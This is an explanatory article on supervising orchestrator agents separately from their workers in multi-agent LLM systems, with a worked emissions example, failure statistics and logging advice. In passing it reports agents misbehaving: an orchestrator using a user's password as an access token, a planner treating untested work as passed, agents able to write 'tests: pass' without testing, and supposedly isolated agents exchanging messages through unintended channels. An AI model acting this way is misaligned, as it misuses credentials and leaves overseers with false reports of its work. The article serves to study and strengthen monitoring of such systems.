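# Supervising orchestrator agents separately from their workers

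## How an orchestrator directs its workers

In a multi-agent system, several AI agents work on one job. Often a single agent, the orchestrator, is in charge. It divides the job, hands the parts to other agents, called workers, reads what they return and decides when the job is done. Vendors and researchers also call the orchestrator a lead agent or root agent, and a worker a subagent or delegate.

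An agent, in this setting, is a large language model (LLM) that can act as well as produce text. Surrounding software lets the model request a tool, such as a web search or a file reader. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again, repeating this until the model stops requesting tools. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), Anthropic's engineering account of a search product that runs on the company's Claude models, defines agents as LLMs "autonomously using tools in a loop".

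*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, distinguishes the agent from the harness. The agent is the policy that picks the next action. The harness is the surrounding software, which consists of the control loop, the sandbox where tools run, the memory, the retry logic and the code that starts further agents. Anyone who supervises an orchestrator needs this distinction because the harness is ordinary code and, bugs aside, enforces a limit every time, while an instruction to a model only makes the desired behaviour more likely.

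During a run, an agent works from the text that the harness has put in its context window, which is the text the model can take in at once. A person can later check what each agent was given by reading the trace, which records the agents' inputs, outputs and tool calls in order.

### A run with twelve plants

Suppose a company asks an orchestrator for the total carbon dioxide emissions of its twelve plants in 2025, and the run goes without errors. The company keeps one emissions file per plant. Plants 1 to 11 emitted 100 tonnes each and plant 12 emitted 300, so the correct total is 11 × 100 + 300 = 1,400 tonnes.

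The orchestrator begins by dividing the task, before any worker is running. It sees the user's request, the list of twelve plants, its own standing instructions and a description of the available tools and workers. Anthropic's engineers found that agents were bad at judging how many parts to make, so they wrote scaling rules into the orchestrator's instructions. For its research product, Anthropic specified one agent making 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four workers making 10 to 15 calls each for a direct comparison, and more than ten workers for complex research.

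How the orchestrator divides a task matters as much as how many parts it creates. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* recommends dividing work by context rather than by type. For example, the agent that writes a software feature should also write its tests, because it already has the knowledge to write them. For the plants, that means giving each worker three whole plants. If one worker opened the files, another extracted the figures and another added them up, each handover would lose information. The orchestrator settles on four parts and saves the plan outside its context window. Anthropic's 2025 research product also saved its plan this way, because the harness cut off any context beyond 200,000 tokens, which could have included the plan.

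Next the orchestrator chooses its workers. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK* describes a toolkit in which a developer can define several types of worker, each with a description, instructions, a list of permitted tools and, optionally, a different model. The orchestrator gives each part of the task to the type of worker whose description fits it. OpenAI's multi-agent mode, in beta with the GPT-6.2 models and others, gives every worker the orchestrator's model and tools, so a developer can't make one worker read-only simply by leaving tools off its list. The plant run uses four identical workers, A to D, which are permitted only to read the emissions files.

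Then come the assignments. An assignment is the instruction, context and permissions that the orchestrator gives one worker, and Anthropic lists what the text of a good one contains: an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Worker D receives this:

> Find the 2025 emissions of plants 10, 11 and 12 in the company's emissions files. Use only those files and cover no other plant. Report one figure per plant in tonnes, name the source file for each figure, and give the sum.

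Workers A, B and C receive the same text with their own plant numbers. In Anthropic's toolkit, the orchestrator passes down only this text. A new worker also gets its own standing instructions, the project's general instruction file and its tool definitions. It does not get the orchestrator's conversation, tool results or instructions, so it won't learn from the orchestrator about a file path or decision left out of the assignment. Worker D can't tell from its assignment that plants 1 to 9 exist, or that anyone wants a total for the company.

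Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a report from the Gradient Institute in Australia, note that workers in such a system generally cannot see the full task. Some workers start with more context. Anthropic offers a "fork", a worker that starts with a copy of the orchestrator's conversation so far, and workers that can message one another start with a list of the other named agents in the session. A supervisor has to find out which kind of worker a system uses before assuming what a worker knew.

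After launching its workers, an orchestrator either waits or does other work. The orchestrator in Anthropic's 2025 research product waited for a whole set of workers to finish. This kept coordination simple, but the orchestrator could not redirect a worker midway, and one slow search could delay everything. In Anthropic's current toolkit, workers run in the background by default. The orchestrator gets a launch notice at once and the report in a later turn, and it waits only when its next action needs the report. OpenAI's orchestrators can also message a worker, give it a further task, interrupt it, or request a list of all agents and their statuses. Meanwhile, the worker sees its assignment and whatever its own tools return.

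The orchestrator gets back a worker report. In Anthropic's toolkit, this is only the worker's final message, while the files the worker opened and its intermediate results stay in the worker's own context. The harness stores the worker's transcript in a separate file, so the trace can hold far more than the orchestrator read. If a worker reaches its turn limit, the harness marks the output as partial. If a technical error such as a rate limit ends the worker early, the harness does not deliver the error message as if it were a result.

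The four assignments and the four reports fit in one table.

| Worker | Plants in the assignment | Figures in the report (tonnes) | Sum in the report (tonnes) |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 100, 100, 100 | 300 |
| B | 4, 5, 6 | 100, 100, 100 | 300 |
| C | 7, 8, 9 | 100, 100, 100 | 300 |
| D | 10, 11, 12 | 100, 100, 300 | 500 |

As reports arrive the orchestrator updates its ledger, the running record of which parts are assigned, finished, failed or waiting. Workers don't see it. Suppose A and C report first:

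| Part | Worker | After launch | After reports from A and C | After all four reports |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Plants 1–3 | A | assigned | finished, 300 | finished, 300 |
| Plants 4–6 | B | assigned | assigned | finished, 300 |
| Plants 7–9 | C | assigned | finished, 300 | finished, 300 |
| Plants 10–12 | D | assigned | assigned | finished, 500 |
| Total so far (tonnes) | | 0 | 600 | 1,400 |

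The middle column shows why the ledger matters. At that point the orchestrator has two complete, correct reports and a total of 600 tonnes, and it can tell only from the two open rows that 600 is not the answer.

Once all four rows are finished, the orchestrator combines the results: 300 + 300 + 300 + 500 = 1,400. To decide whether to stop, it compares the reports with the original list. Each of the twelve plants appears exactly once, so it returns 1,400 tonnes to the user. If a plant had been missing, it could have started another round. In Anthropic's research product, the orchestrator makes the same decision after each round and may start more workers or change its strategy. Once it has enough information, a separate agent adds the citations. In our example, workers A to D have ended by the time the orchestrator returns the total, and none of them has seen it. The orchestrator can make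 a mistake at any of these steps even if all four workers do exactly what it asked.

### Fixed workflows and groups of equal agents

Some systems call a language model many times without an orchestrator. Reid and colleagues reserve the term "LLM workflow" for a predefined pipeline of model calls, which they do not count as an agent. A programmer could handle the plants this way, with a script that goes through twelve files, asks a model to read the figure in each and adds the figures in code. The division of work is then fixed before the run starts, so a person can check it once by reading the script. However, the script does only what the programmer foresaw. Anthropic's toolkit has an intermediate option for runs with dozens to hundreds of agents, which moves the coordination out of the orchestrator's conversation and into a script that the harness executes.

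The other extreme is a group of equal agents, which Reid and colleagues call a collaborative swarm. The agents share one goal, talk to each other often, and divide and combine the work among themselves. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes a version called "shared state", in which the agents coordinate by reading from and writing to a common store. If one agent stops, the rest continue, whereas the failure of an orchestrator halts everything. But two agents may duplicate work, or keep answering each other's notes without making progress. For the plants, the agents could tick off names on a common list, but someone would still have to decide which agent adds up the figures and when.

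An orchestrator puts the decisions about the whole job in one place, so a supervisor knows where to look. But Reid and colleagues point out that if the orchestrator divides the task or chooses workers poorly, it affects every agent downstream. Anthropic still recommends starting with this arrangement for most multi-agent systems, saying that it handles the widest range of problems with the least coordination.

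### When several agents are worth their cost

In Anthropic's own testing, multi-agent systems typically used 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on an equivalent task. The extra tokens go to repeating context for each agent, sending messages between agents and writing summaries at each handover. In older figures from Anthropic's research product, a single agent used about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a multi-agent system used about 15 times as many. The multi-agent system therefore used a little under 4 times as many tokens as the single agent, which is near the low end of the range.

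It is less clear how much those tokens improve results. On an internal research test in 2025, Claude Opus 4 directing Claude Sonnet 4 workers outperformed Claude Opus 4 alone by 90.2%. But when the same engineers analysed results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Some of the benefit of using several agents therefore probably comes from using more tokens. A later gain is much smaller: according to Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design*, the ability to start workers improved Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp results by 2.8% over the best single-agent runs. The two gains come from different tests and were both reported by the vendor, so they don't establish a trend, but the 90% figure isn't a sound basis for budgeting.

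Anthropic's engineers cut research time by up to 90% on complex queries by running workers and searches in parallel, but they were comparing against their own earlier agents, which searched one step at a time. Anthropic also warns that a multi-agent system often takes longer overall than a single agent because it does much more computation, and says the main benefit of running agents in parallel is thoroughness.

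Anthropic advises starting with one agent and adding others in three situations: when leftover material from one subtask clutters the context and harms the next, when parts of the work can run in parallel, and when separate tools or instructions make the agents more reliable. It has seen teams spend months on elaborate multi-agent designs, only to find that better instructions for a single agent worked as well. OpenAI gives similar advice. It recommends several agents for independent, bounded tasks, and one agent when each step depends on the last, when agents would compete to change the same resource, when the job needs a fixed order of execution, or when the job is small enough for one short run. The plant job is that small, since one agent could open all twelve files itself, but it is used as the example here because anyone can check the sum by hand.

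Newer models have changed parts of this advice. In 2025, Anthropic's engineers thought most coding was a poor fit for multi-agent systems, partly because models were "not yet great" at delegating in real time. Anthropic's later *Prompting Claude Opus 5* reports that the model coordinates teams of workers well but starts workers more readily than its predecessors. To avoid too much delegation, it tells developers to reserve workers for large, independent pieces of work and to keep their number low.

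It has also withdrawn a recommendation for this model. *Building multi-agent systems* praised using a separate worker to verify results, but developers using Opus 5 should delete instructions to "use a subagent to verify", because the model checks its own work unprompted and the extra pass wastes tokens. This finding concerns cost and output quality, and does not settle whether an orchestrator needs an independent monitor.

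The 3-to-10 figure predates Opus 5 (Anthropic's code examples beside it use Claude Sonnet 4.5), and the Opus 5 guide repeats the warning about cost without giving a new multiple. The figure is best treated as a rough estimate until it can be measured on the system in question. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* now lists delegation among the behaviours that vary by model, and tells developers to re-check any technique measured on one model before applying it to another.

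Advice in a prompt only steers the orchestrator, so the harness should also set hard limits. Anthropic lets developers cap how deeply workers can start workers of their own, how many run at once, and how much a run may spend. OpenAI allows three active workers at a time by default, but sets no fixed limit on the depth of the tree or the total number of workers a run creates.

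## Why checking every worker can miss an orchestrator's error

Suppose the orchestrator in the plant job leaves plant 12 out of worker D's assignment. Worker D looks up plants 10 and 11, reports 100 tonnes for each and names the right files. The other three workers' reports are correct too. The orchestrator adds 300 + 300 + 300 + 200 and returns 1,100 tonnes, which is 300 tonnes too low. Anyone who compares each report with its assignment will find four correct reports.

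A worker check compares a worker's output with its assignment. An orchestrator check tests whether the assignments together cover the user's goal, whether they went to suitable workers, and whether the orchestrator combined the reports correctly. If an assignment is wrong, every worker check can still pass while the orchestrator check fails, because worker checks don't test the assignment itself.

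Leaving out a plant is only one way to get there. In each of these runs all four workers do exactly what the orchestrator asked:

| Orchestrator's error | Worker D's report (tonnes) | Total returned (correct: 1,400) | Evidence that exposes it |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Leaves plant 12 out of D's assignment | 100 + 100 = 200 | 1,100 | The user's list of twelve plants |
| Gives plant 9 to D as well as to C | 100 + 100 + 100 + 300 = 600 | 1,500 | C's and D's assignments side by side |
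| Stops before D has reported | 500, too late | 900 | The open row in the ledger |

Checking the workers more carefully would not help. *Global Coherence* (2026), a theoretical paper on teams of agents, proves that a policy can guarantee a valid action only if some single action is valid in every situation consistent with what it observes. If *k* situations look identical and have no valid action in common, the best randomised policy succeeds with probability 1/*k*. The theorem also applies to a checker, whose verdict is an action. Someone who sees only worker D's assignment and report can't tell whether the user asked about eleven plants or twelve. The right verdict on the assignment is "accept" in one case and "reject" in the other, so *k* is 2 and the checker can't guarantee better than an even chance of being right. The checker needs to read the user's request to know which verdict is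 right, because rereading D's report adds no information.

The same paper gives the example of a team-wide spending limit that no single agent is responsible for. Each step looks right, but the team spends about three times its budget. Reid and colleagues argue more generally that agents that are each safe may not be safe together. Safety engineers knew this before language models existed. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) draws on earlier accident research to argue that controllers can interact to cause an accident even when every component works as designed, so checking components can't replace checking the whole system.

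### What an orchestrator check requires

A worker check examines a report, while an orchestrator check examines decisions, some of which can be bad without leaving a faulty message behind. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026), a study of coding agents, describes a run in which Claude Code assigned a worker to search for counterexamples to some argument-parsing code. A rate limit interrupted the worker. The orchestrator neither restarted it nor took over the search, and the run timed out. A person reading the messages one by one would not find this error, because it was a failure to act.

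A monitor can judge a worker's report from the assignment, the report and perhaps the worker's sources. To judge the orchestrator, it needs the user's goal, the roster of available workers and their tools, and the history of the run up to the decision. Suppose plant 12's file is a scanned image, and worker D, which can read only text, truthfully reports that it could not read the file. The monitor needs the roster to know whether another worker could have read it. Even with all this evidence, the monitor can't observe the orchestrator's reasoning directly. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes a harness for personal agents, warns that after a failure someone has to reconstruct the full reasoning trace to tell whether the fault lay in the division of the task, a worker's execution or the handover between them.

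A worker's report is judged against its assignment, while an orchestrator's decision is judged by whether a better one was available at the time, given what the orchestrator could know. Choosing a worker that later hits a rate limit isn't a mistake if nothing indicated the limit beforehand, but ignoring the unfinished work afterwards is. *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of how well models act as orchestrators, uses criteria of this kind. Its judges assess whether the model chosen for a worker suits the role and the available model descriptions, and whether the task's structure justifies the number of workers.

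A worker check has to wait for a report, and by then the orchestrator has already divided the task. According to *SemaClaw*, the orchestrator's errors reach all downstream workers before anyone can detect them. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark for tracing failures to their source, found that failures in two hand-built systems, Magentic-One and SWE-Agent, clustered in the early steps, where the central orchestrator plans and routes the work. Such errors often became visible only when later work failed. The benchmark attributes 18–29% of failures to orchestrators or planners, though researchers dispute that share. If a monitor compares the assignments with the list of plants before the workers start, correcting an error means editing one sentence.

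Finally, an orchestrator's monitor needs different powers from someone who checks workers. Someone who checks workers can reject a report or order a worker to try again. Neither helps with the missing plant, since D would redo plants 10 and 11 and be right again. The orchestrator's monitor has to be able to hold back an assignment, move a part to another worker and block the final answer. It could also stop a good run by mistake, so someone has to check the monitor too. *Agent Mesh* (2026), a study of failures in a single system, describes correct workers that could not finish because of the reliability software around them, including an enforcement gate that blocked correct work.

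### Thirty decisions with a 2% error rate

Small error rates add up over a run. Assume that every worker is perfect. The orchestrator makes 30 decisions, and each has a 2% chance, independent of the others, of being an error from which the run can't recover. The run succeeds only if all 30 decisions are sound:

0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.545

So it succeeds about 55% of the time. Checking the workers can't raise that figure, because they make no errors to catch. A monitor that caught and repaired half of the orchestrator's errors would cut the error rate to 1% per decision and raise the success rate to about 74%. To reach a 95% success rate without a monitor, the orchestrator would have to make no more than about one error in 585 decisions.

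The 2% error rate and the 30 decisions are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. With the same 2% rate at every decision, the success rate could be anywhere from 40%, if no run contained more than one error, to 98%, if the errors all fell in the same runs. Real errors probably cluster to some extent, since an orchestrator that has misunderstood the request will get many later decisions wrong too. The calculation also treats all decisions as equally important, counts a nearly correct answer as a failure, and leaves out the effects of a monitor's false alarms.

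It also leaves out recovery. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports completing a task of that length without errors, which would be practically impossible if even 0.01% of steps, let alone 2%, contained an error that nobody repaired. The method breaks the task into the smallest possible steps, gives each one to an agent that deals with nothing else, and corrects errors along the way. A long run therefore doesn't have to fail just because it is long. But the paper calls the choice of how finely to divide the task critical, and that is one of the decisions an orchestrator might get wrong.

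An orchestrator's errors may be both uneven and damaging. Reid and colleagues argue that an orchestrator's cognitive limitations can become bottlenecks for the whole system, for example if it performs worse as a job grows more complex. They describe language models' abilities as "spiky" because a model may write expert code and then fail at a basic web page. Success on one kind of job is therefore weak evidence of success on another. Small changes in wording can change a model's behaviour, and the same input can lead to different actions.

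Models can also forget instructions or lose track of the objective as a conversation grows. This is a particular problem for an orchestrator, because its conversation often lasts the whole run, while each worker starts fresh. The orchestrator also can't count on workers to correct it, since Reid and colleagues find that agents typically accept flawed input from one another without questioning it. The researchers aim to identify ways of failing and don't estimate how often each one occurs.

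### Failures in 1,642 recorded runs

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) counted failures in 1,642 traces from seven open-source frameworks that worked on programming, mathematics and general assistance. They sorted the failures into 14 modes, which make up their Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST).

Six experts read 150 traces, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each, and built the categories from what they saw. Three annotators then independently labelled 15 traces in three rounds of five, revising the definitions after each round. Their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. To label the full collection, the researchers gave a language model, OpenAI's o1, each trace with the definitions and some labelled examples. Its agreement with the human experts reached a kappa of 0.77. It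 found 77% of the failures the experts had marked, and the experts had also marked about 83% of the failures it found. The percentages below therefore rest mostly on one model's judgement, calibrated on a small sample labelled by humans.

| Failure mode | Share | What happens | Whose duty in an orchestrated system |
| :- | -: | :- | :- |
| *System design issues* | | | |
| Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% | An agent breaks a requirement of the task | Any agent |
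| Disobeying the role specification | 1.5% | An agent behaves like a different one | Any agent |
| Step repetition | 15.7% | An agent redoes finished work | Any agent |
| Loss of conversation history | 2.8% | An agent reverts to an earlier state | Any agent |
| Unaware of termination conditions | 12.4% | Agents carry on when they should stop | Orchestrator |
| *Inter-agent misalignment* | | | |
| Conversation reset | 2.2% | An agent restarts a dialogue for no reason | Any agent |
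| Failing to ask for clarification | 6.8% | An agent acts on unclear information | Any agent |
| Task derailment | 7.4% | An agent drifts from the goal | Any agent |
| Information withholding | 0.85% | An agent keeps back what another needs | Any agent |
| Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% | An agent disregards a report or advice | Any agent |
| Reasoning-action mismatch | 13.2% | An agent acts against its own reasoning | Any agent |
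| *Task verification* | | | |
| Premature termination | 6.2% | Work ends before it meets the goal | Orchestrator |
| No or incomplete verification | 8.2% | Nobody checks the outcome properly | Orchestrator |
| Incorrect verification | 9.1% | A check lets an error through | Orchestrator |

The shares add up to 100%, so they are proportions of all the failures o1 labelled, not of runs. Cemri and colleagues did not sort the modes by agent, so the last column is based on a comparison of each mode's definition with an orchestrator's job. The four modes marked "orchestrator" make up 35.9% of the total, but this does not measure the share of failures that orchestrators caused. In the paper's example of premature termination, a worker claims to have made an edit that it never made. Conversely, an orchestrator can commit most of the "any agent" errors. For example, it repeats a step when it assigns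 finished work again, and it withholds information when it leaves a necessary file path out of an assignment.

The percentages are also dated, since most of the runs used GPT-4, GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The systems failed between 41% and 86.7% of the time on the tests each was given. The categories have held up better, and *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies them to one agent system running on newer models. With Gemini 3 Flash, incorrect verification appeared in 66% of failed runs but only 14% of successful ones. The gap was similarly wide with Kimi K2 (83% against 43%) and GPT-OSS-120B (94% against 50%). Cemri and colleagues had found almost no gap in ChatDev, a simulated software company (25% against 20%). The failures that deserve the most attention therefore seem to depend on the system.

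Which failure modes can occur also depends on how the agents share information. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that three of the failure modes (loss of history, conversation reset and step repetition) presuppose a shared process, and finds no counterpart for them in teams whose agents each keep a private context.

Two of Cemri and colleagues' cases show how a fault can lie between an orchestrator and a worker. Both come from AppWorld, a benchmark with simulated versions of everyday apps. The researchers gave each app its own agent and put an orchestrator, called the "supervisor", in charge. The supervisor received the task, held the user's login details and talked to the app agents one at a time.

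In one run, the phone agent did not tell the orchestrator what format a username had to have, and the orchestrator did not ask. The logins kept failing, and the task failed as a result. Cemri and colleagues label this information withholding. A good check on the phone agent might have caught the omission, but it would have missed the orchestrator's part in the failure, which was to keep trying after repeated refusals without asking why. A monitor has to look at the attempts as a series to see that.

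In the other run, the user wanted a five-star rating for every song in their Spotify playlists. The Spotify agent correctly asked for an access token. The orchestrator looked up the user's passwords and used one as the token. A check on the Spotify agent's request would have found nothing to correct.

### Following the protocol and verifying the result

An orchestrator can also complete every step of its procedure and return a wrong answer. In *The Responsibility Vacuum*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) distinguish a coordination contract, which guarantees that agents followed the agreed protocol and reached a declared end state, from a verification contract, which guarantees that the result is correct and sufficient. They argue that orchestration software is deliberately designed to provide only the coordination contract. In their view, problems arise when an organisation treats "complete" as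 if it meant "correct".

The paper illustrates this with a few lines of code. A session counts as complete if the output contains the word "COMPLETE", no task is still open and there are at least two confirmations. None of these conditions requires anyone to run a test. A later component accepts the work if it contains the text "tests: pass", which an agent can write without testing anything.

The run that left out plant 12 would satisfy this kind of contract. The orchestrator never assigned that plant, so the ledger has no row for it, and all four rows in the ledger are finished.

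Romanchuk and Bondar's code is schematic and they report no measurements, but Cemri and colleagues recorded a real case in HyperAgent, a software repair framework in which a planner directs several workers. During one repair, the worker responsible for running the tests said its output was "just an example". The planner thanked it for running the test and proceeded as if the tests had passed. The exchange followed the protocol, since the planner had asked for a test and received a reply.

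Romanchuk and Bondar also argue that extra automated checks can weaken human review. A reviewer with limited time turns to the signals that are quickest to check, so with each additional green tick they read less of the actual work. If they are right, a screen full of passed worker checks could make a reviewer less likely to notice the missing plant. This is plausible, but they offer no data to support it. One of their remedies is to make someone responsible for a whole batch of decisions instead of each decision separately. In an orchestrated run, that person would be responsible for the combined result.

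### When less supervision is enough

Checking only the final output is enough if someone has a complete test for it, has the resources to run that test, and can undo anything the agents have already done. For example, an accountant who adds up all twelve files will reject a total of 1,100 tonnes without reading any assignments. But a user who could easily add up the files would have little need for the agents, and a user without an independent total would find 1,100 tonnes as plausible as 1,400.

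Final checks are also often weak. Cemri and colleagues found that many verifiers did only superficial checks, such as whether code compiled, even when they were told to be thorough. A chess program passed ChatDev's reviews with bugs because no agent had tested it against the rules of chess. A final check also comes too late to stop emails that workers send during the task.

A correct answer may be weak evidence of how well an orchestrator divides work. *OrchestraBench* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 solve simple arithmetic problems either in one step or by a three-step plan. Every final answer was correct both ways. The planned runs produced all the intermediate results in the reference solution, while the one-step runs produced only 37% of them. That gap is largely due to the setup, since a one-step run has no plan to show. Missing intermediate results do no harm in easy arithmetic, but they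 become a problem when someone has to find an error halfway through a long job or restart from the last correct result.

A better model needs less supervision. At an error rate of 0.1% per decision, a run of 30 decisions succeeds 97% of the time, which may be good enough for a job where errors matter little. However, people tend to give better models longer jobs. An orchestrator that errs in 0.2% of its decisions succeeds only 55% of the time if it has to make 300 of them.

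Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better models alone will not remove all the failures in MAST, because even capable people fail in a badly designed organisation. They tested design changes on ChatDev, whose agents play roles such as chief executive, chief technology officer and programmer. In some runs, a subordinate agent ended a discussion with the chief executive too early. The researchers rewrote the role instructions so that only the superior agent could end a conversation and reviewers had to look for edge cases. On 32 programming tasks, the success rate rose from 25.0% to 34.4%. It reached 40.6% with a different change, which let work go back for revision until the chief technology officer confirmed that it satisfied every review, up to a maximum number of rounds.

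Both repairs changed who decides that the work is finished, and neither required a new model. But the percentages correspond to 8, 11 and 13 tasks out of 32, so the larger gain was five tasks, and 19 still failed. On HumanEval, an easier programming test, the score rose only from 89.6% to 91.5%. The experiment shows that changing the design can help when the model stays the same, but not that a much better model would still need that help.

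A comparison elsewhere in the paper suggests that the framework and the model both matter. With the open model Qwen2.5-Coder, agents failed to recognise that they should stop in 94 of 100 ChatDev runs, but in only 3 of 100 runs of MetaGPT, a framework that organises its agents as an assembly line. When the researchers used the weaker CodeLlama in MetaGPT instead, the number of runs with this failure rose from 3 to 76.

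Orchestrators in more recent systems still make errors. Besides the interrupted worker in Claude Code, *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* describes a run in which Kimi Code started 17 workers to investigate how a log-highlighting program behaved and assigned none of them to write the replacement. All 17 could have done their jobs perfectly without producing a line of the program. The orchestrator waited for their findings before it began the implementation, so the run lost much of the benefit of working in parallel. These cases don't show how common such errors are.

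A single agent is often the best choice, and Anthropic and OpenAI both advise using one for small jobs. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) found that on search tasks, delegation did not consistently improve accuracy over one agent that used the tools directly, even though the tasks were independent and so should have been easy to delegate. Much of the trouble arose when work passed between agents. The orchestrator might never learn that a worker had failed to retrieve something, or that it had sources that would support its answer. Telling workers to report their failures helped only a little. Passing on their complete traces could help more, but would use up the context that delegation is meant to save.

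A single agent has no handovers at which to lose information, but it also gives up a possible safeguard. Reid and colleagues note that several agents can sometimes correct one another's errors by voting. A single agent still has to plan the work, interpret what it finds and decide when to stop, so it can skip plant 12 as easily as an orchestrator can. If it does, the monitor will have no assignments to compare with the list of twelve plants and will have to find the omission in the agent's record of opened files.

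## Recording a run and tracing its failure

A monitor needs both worker D's assignment and the user's list of plants to discover that the assignment left out plant 12. Some logs contain neither, because they record what each agent produced but not what it received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* examined 184 failed runs logged this way and concluded that in at least 21% of them, a developer could not reliably tell what had gone wrong.

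An illustrative trace in the same paper happens to show what such a log loses. A user asks how a first-time visitor should plan three days at Walt Disney World, and a verifier agent later reports that the drafted plan is feasible. That output looks fine, but the verifier's input specified a family, which the user never mentioned. The change is harmless here, but in a real run a check on the verifier would miss an error like this, because the verifier answered the question it received.

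### What to log

For each of the orchestrator's decisions, the harness should save the full, exact text that the model received. Suppose plant 12 is missing from the assignments. If the orchestrator's input contained all twelve plants, the orchestrator made the mistake. If the harness had cut off the end of the list, the harness needs repairing, and a better orchestrator would not have helped.

The saved input should include the list of workers, with their tools and permissions, as the orchestrator saw it at that moment. The current configuration file is a poor substitute, since someone may have edited it after the run. The log should also include the exact text of every assignment and any context or permissions that went with it.

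The log should keep each worker's report in its original form, next to whatever the orchestrator wrote about it. If worker D reports 300 tonnes for plant 12 and the orchestrator notes "100 tonnes each", a reader can find the error only by comparing the two texts. The log should also link each report to its assignment and to the worker's stored transcript.

The ledger changes throughout a run, so its final state may hide an earlier mistake. The harness should therefore record every change with the old value, the new value and the report that prompted it. It should also record messages between workers, including those sent through shared files or unintended channels. In August 2026, for example, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

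The record below covers the orchestrator's decision to accept worker D's report in the error-free plant run. Only the earlier messages are shortened.

| Field | Content |
| :- | :- |
| Run, step and time | Emissions run 1, step 22, 10:42:07 |
| Agent and decision | Orchestrator: accept or reject worker D's report |
| Standing instructions (in the input) | "Divide the job among the workers. Check that their reports cover every item the user listed. Return one answer." |
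| User's request (in the input) | "What were the total carbon dioxide emissions of our twelve plants in 2025?" List attached: plants 1 to 12 |
| Roster and permissions (in the input) | Workers A, B, C and D. Each can read the emissions files and do nothing else |
| Earlier messages (in the input) | Assignments to A, B and C, and their reports: 100 tonnes for each of plants 1 to 9 |
| Assignment to D (in the input) | "Find the 2025 emissions of plants 10, 11 and 12 in the company's emissions files. Use only those files and cover no other plant. Report one figure per plant in tonnes, name the source file for each figure, and give the sum." |
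| D's raw report (in the input) | "Plant 10: 100 tonnes (file plant-10). Plant 11: 100 tonnes (file plant-11). Plant 12: 300 tonnes (file plant-12). Sum: 500 tonnes." |
| D's tool calls (not in the input) | Read plant-10, plant-11 and plant-12. All three calls succeeded |
| Messages between workers | None. The harness gives workers no channel to one another |
| Ledger before (in the input) | Plants 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9 finished, 300 tonnes each. Plants 10–12 assigned. Total 900 |
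| Orchestrator's summary | "Plants 10–12 complete, 500 tonnes." |
| Ledger after | Plants 10–12 finished, 500 tonnes. Total 1,400 |
| Next action | Return 1,400 tonnes to the user |

The labels "in the input" and "not in the input" matter when someone later judges the orchestrator's decision. The orchestrator could not see D's tool calls, so it would be unfair to fault it for overlooking something that appears only there, though a reviewer could reasonably ask why nobody gave it that information.

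*Seeing the Whole Elephant* uses a more general format. Each trace begins with the task, the system's name, the roster of agents with their prompts and tools, and the system's design documents and code. Every step then has a number, the agent's name, its full input, its output and the raw log of any tool call. Someone supervising an orchestrator would have to add separate fields for assignments, summaries and the ledger. The format also assumes that exactly one agent acts at each step. When workers run in parallel, step numbers don't show which reports had reached the orchestrator before it made a decision, so the log also needs arrival times.

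The traces come from a small program that sits between the agents and the model provider. It forwards each request to the model and saves the messages, settings and response, so the agents' code doesn't have to change. However, it can record only what passes through it. If the harness denies a permission or restarts a worker without sending a message to a model, the harness has to log that itself.

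Full logs also collect secrets. The researchers suggest replacing sensitive content with redacted or hashed versions. A hash is a scrambled code that is always the same for the same text. The choice can affect which mistakes a reader can find. In the Spotify run described by Cemri and colleagues, the orchestrator used a password as an access token. Replacing every secret with the word "redacted" would hide that mistake, but if each secret has its own hash, a reader can see the password's hash where a token belongs without learning the password.

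### Finding the decisive step in 220 failed runs

With a full record, it should be possible to work backwards from a wrong answer to the decisive step, where failure became unavoidable. TraceElephant, the benchmark that *Seeing the Whole Elephant* introduces, tests how well language models do this. The researchers collected 380 runs of three systems, of which 220 failed:

| System | How it works | Failed runs |
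| :- | :- | -: |
| Captain-Agent | Assembles a new team of agents for each task | 85 |
| Magentic-One | An orchestrator directs a fixed set of workers | 91 |
| SWE-Agent | A single agent repairs software | 44 |

Captain-Agent and Magentic-One worked on GAIA and AssistantBench, two sets of questions that require web searches and other tools. SWE-Agent has no workers, so the benchmark treats its functions, such as planning and tool use, as separate agents.

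Three people with experience building multi-agent systems named the responsible agent and the decisive step in each failed run. Their initial agreement, measured with Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. The annotators then discussed the uncertain cases until they all agreed. The paper says the traces were divided evenly among the three, but doesn't say how many had more than one annotator at the start, so it's hard to tell how many traces were used to calculate the agreement figures.

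The best method that worked from the trace alone used a GPT-4o agent that could skim all the outputs and open the full input and output of any step. On average across the three systems, it named the right agent in 65.9% of runs and the right step in 30.3%. The researchers had given it the correct answer to the original task or, for software, the test results. Without that information, the figures fell to 59.1% and 26.1%. People who supervise live runs usually don't have that information either.

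The researchers then removed parts of the record:

| What the tracing agent could read | Right agent | Right step |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| No metadata | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither metadata nor inputs | 54% | 17% |

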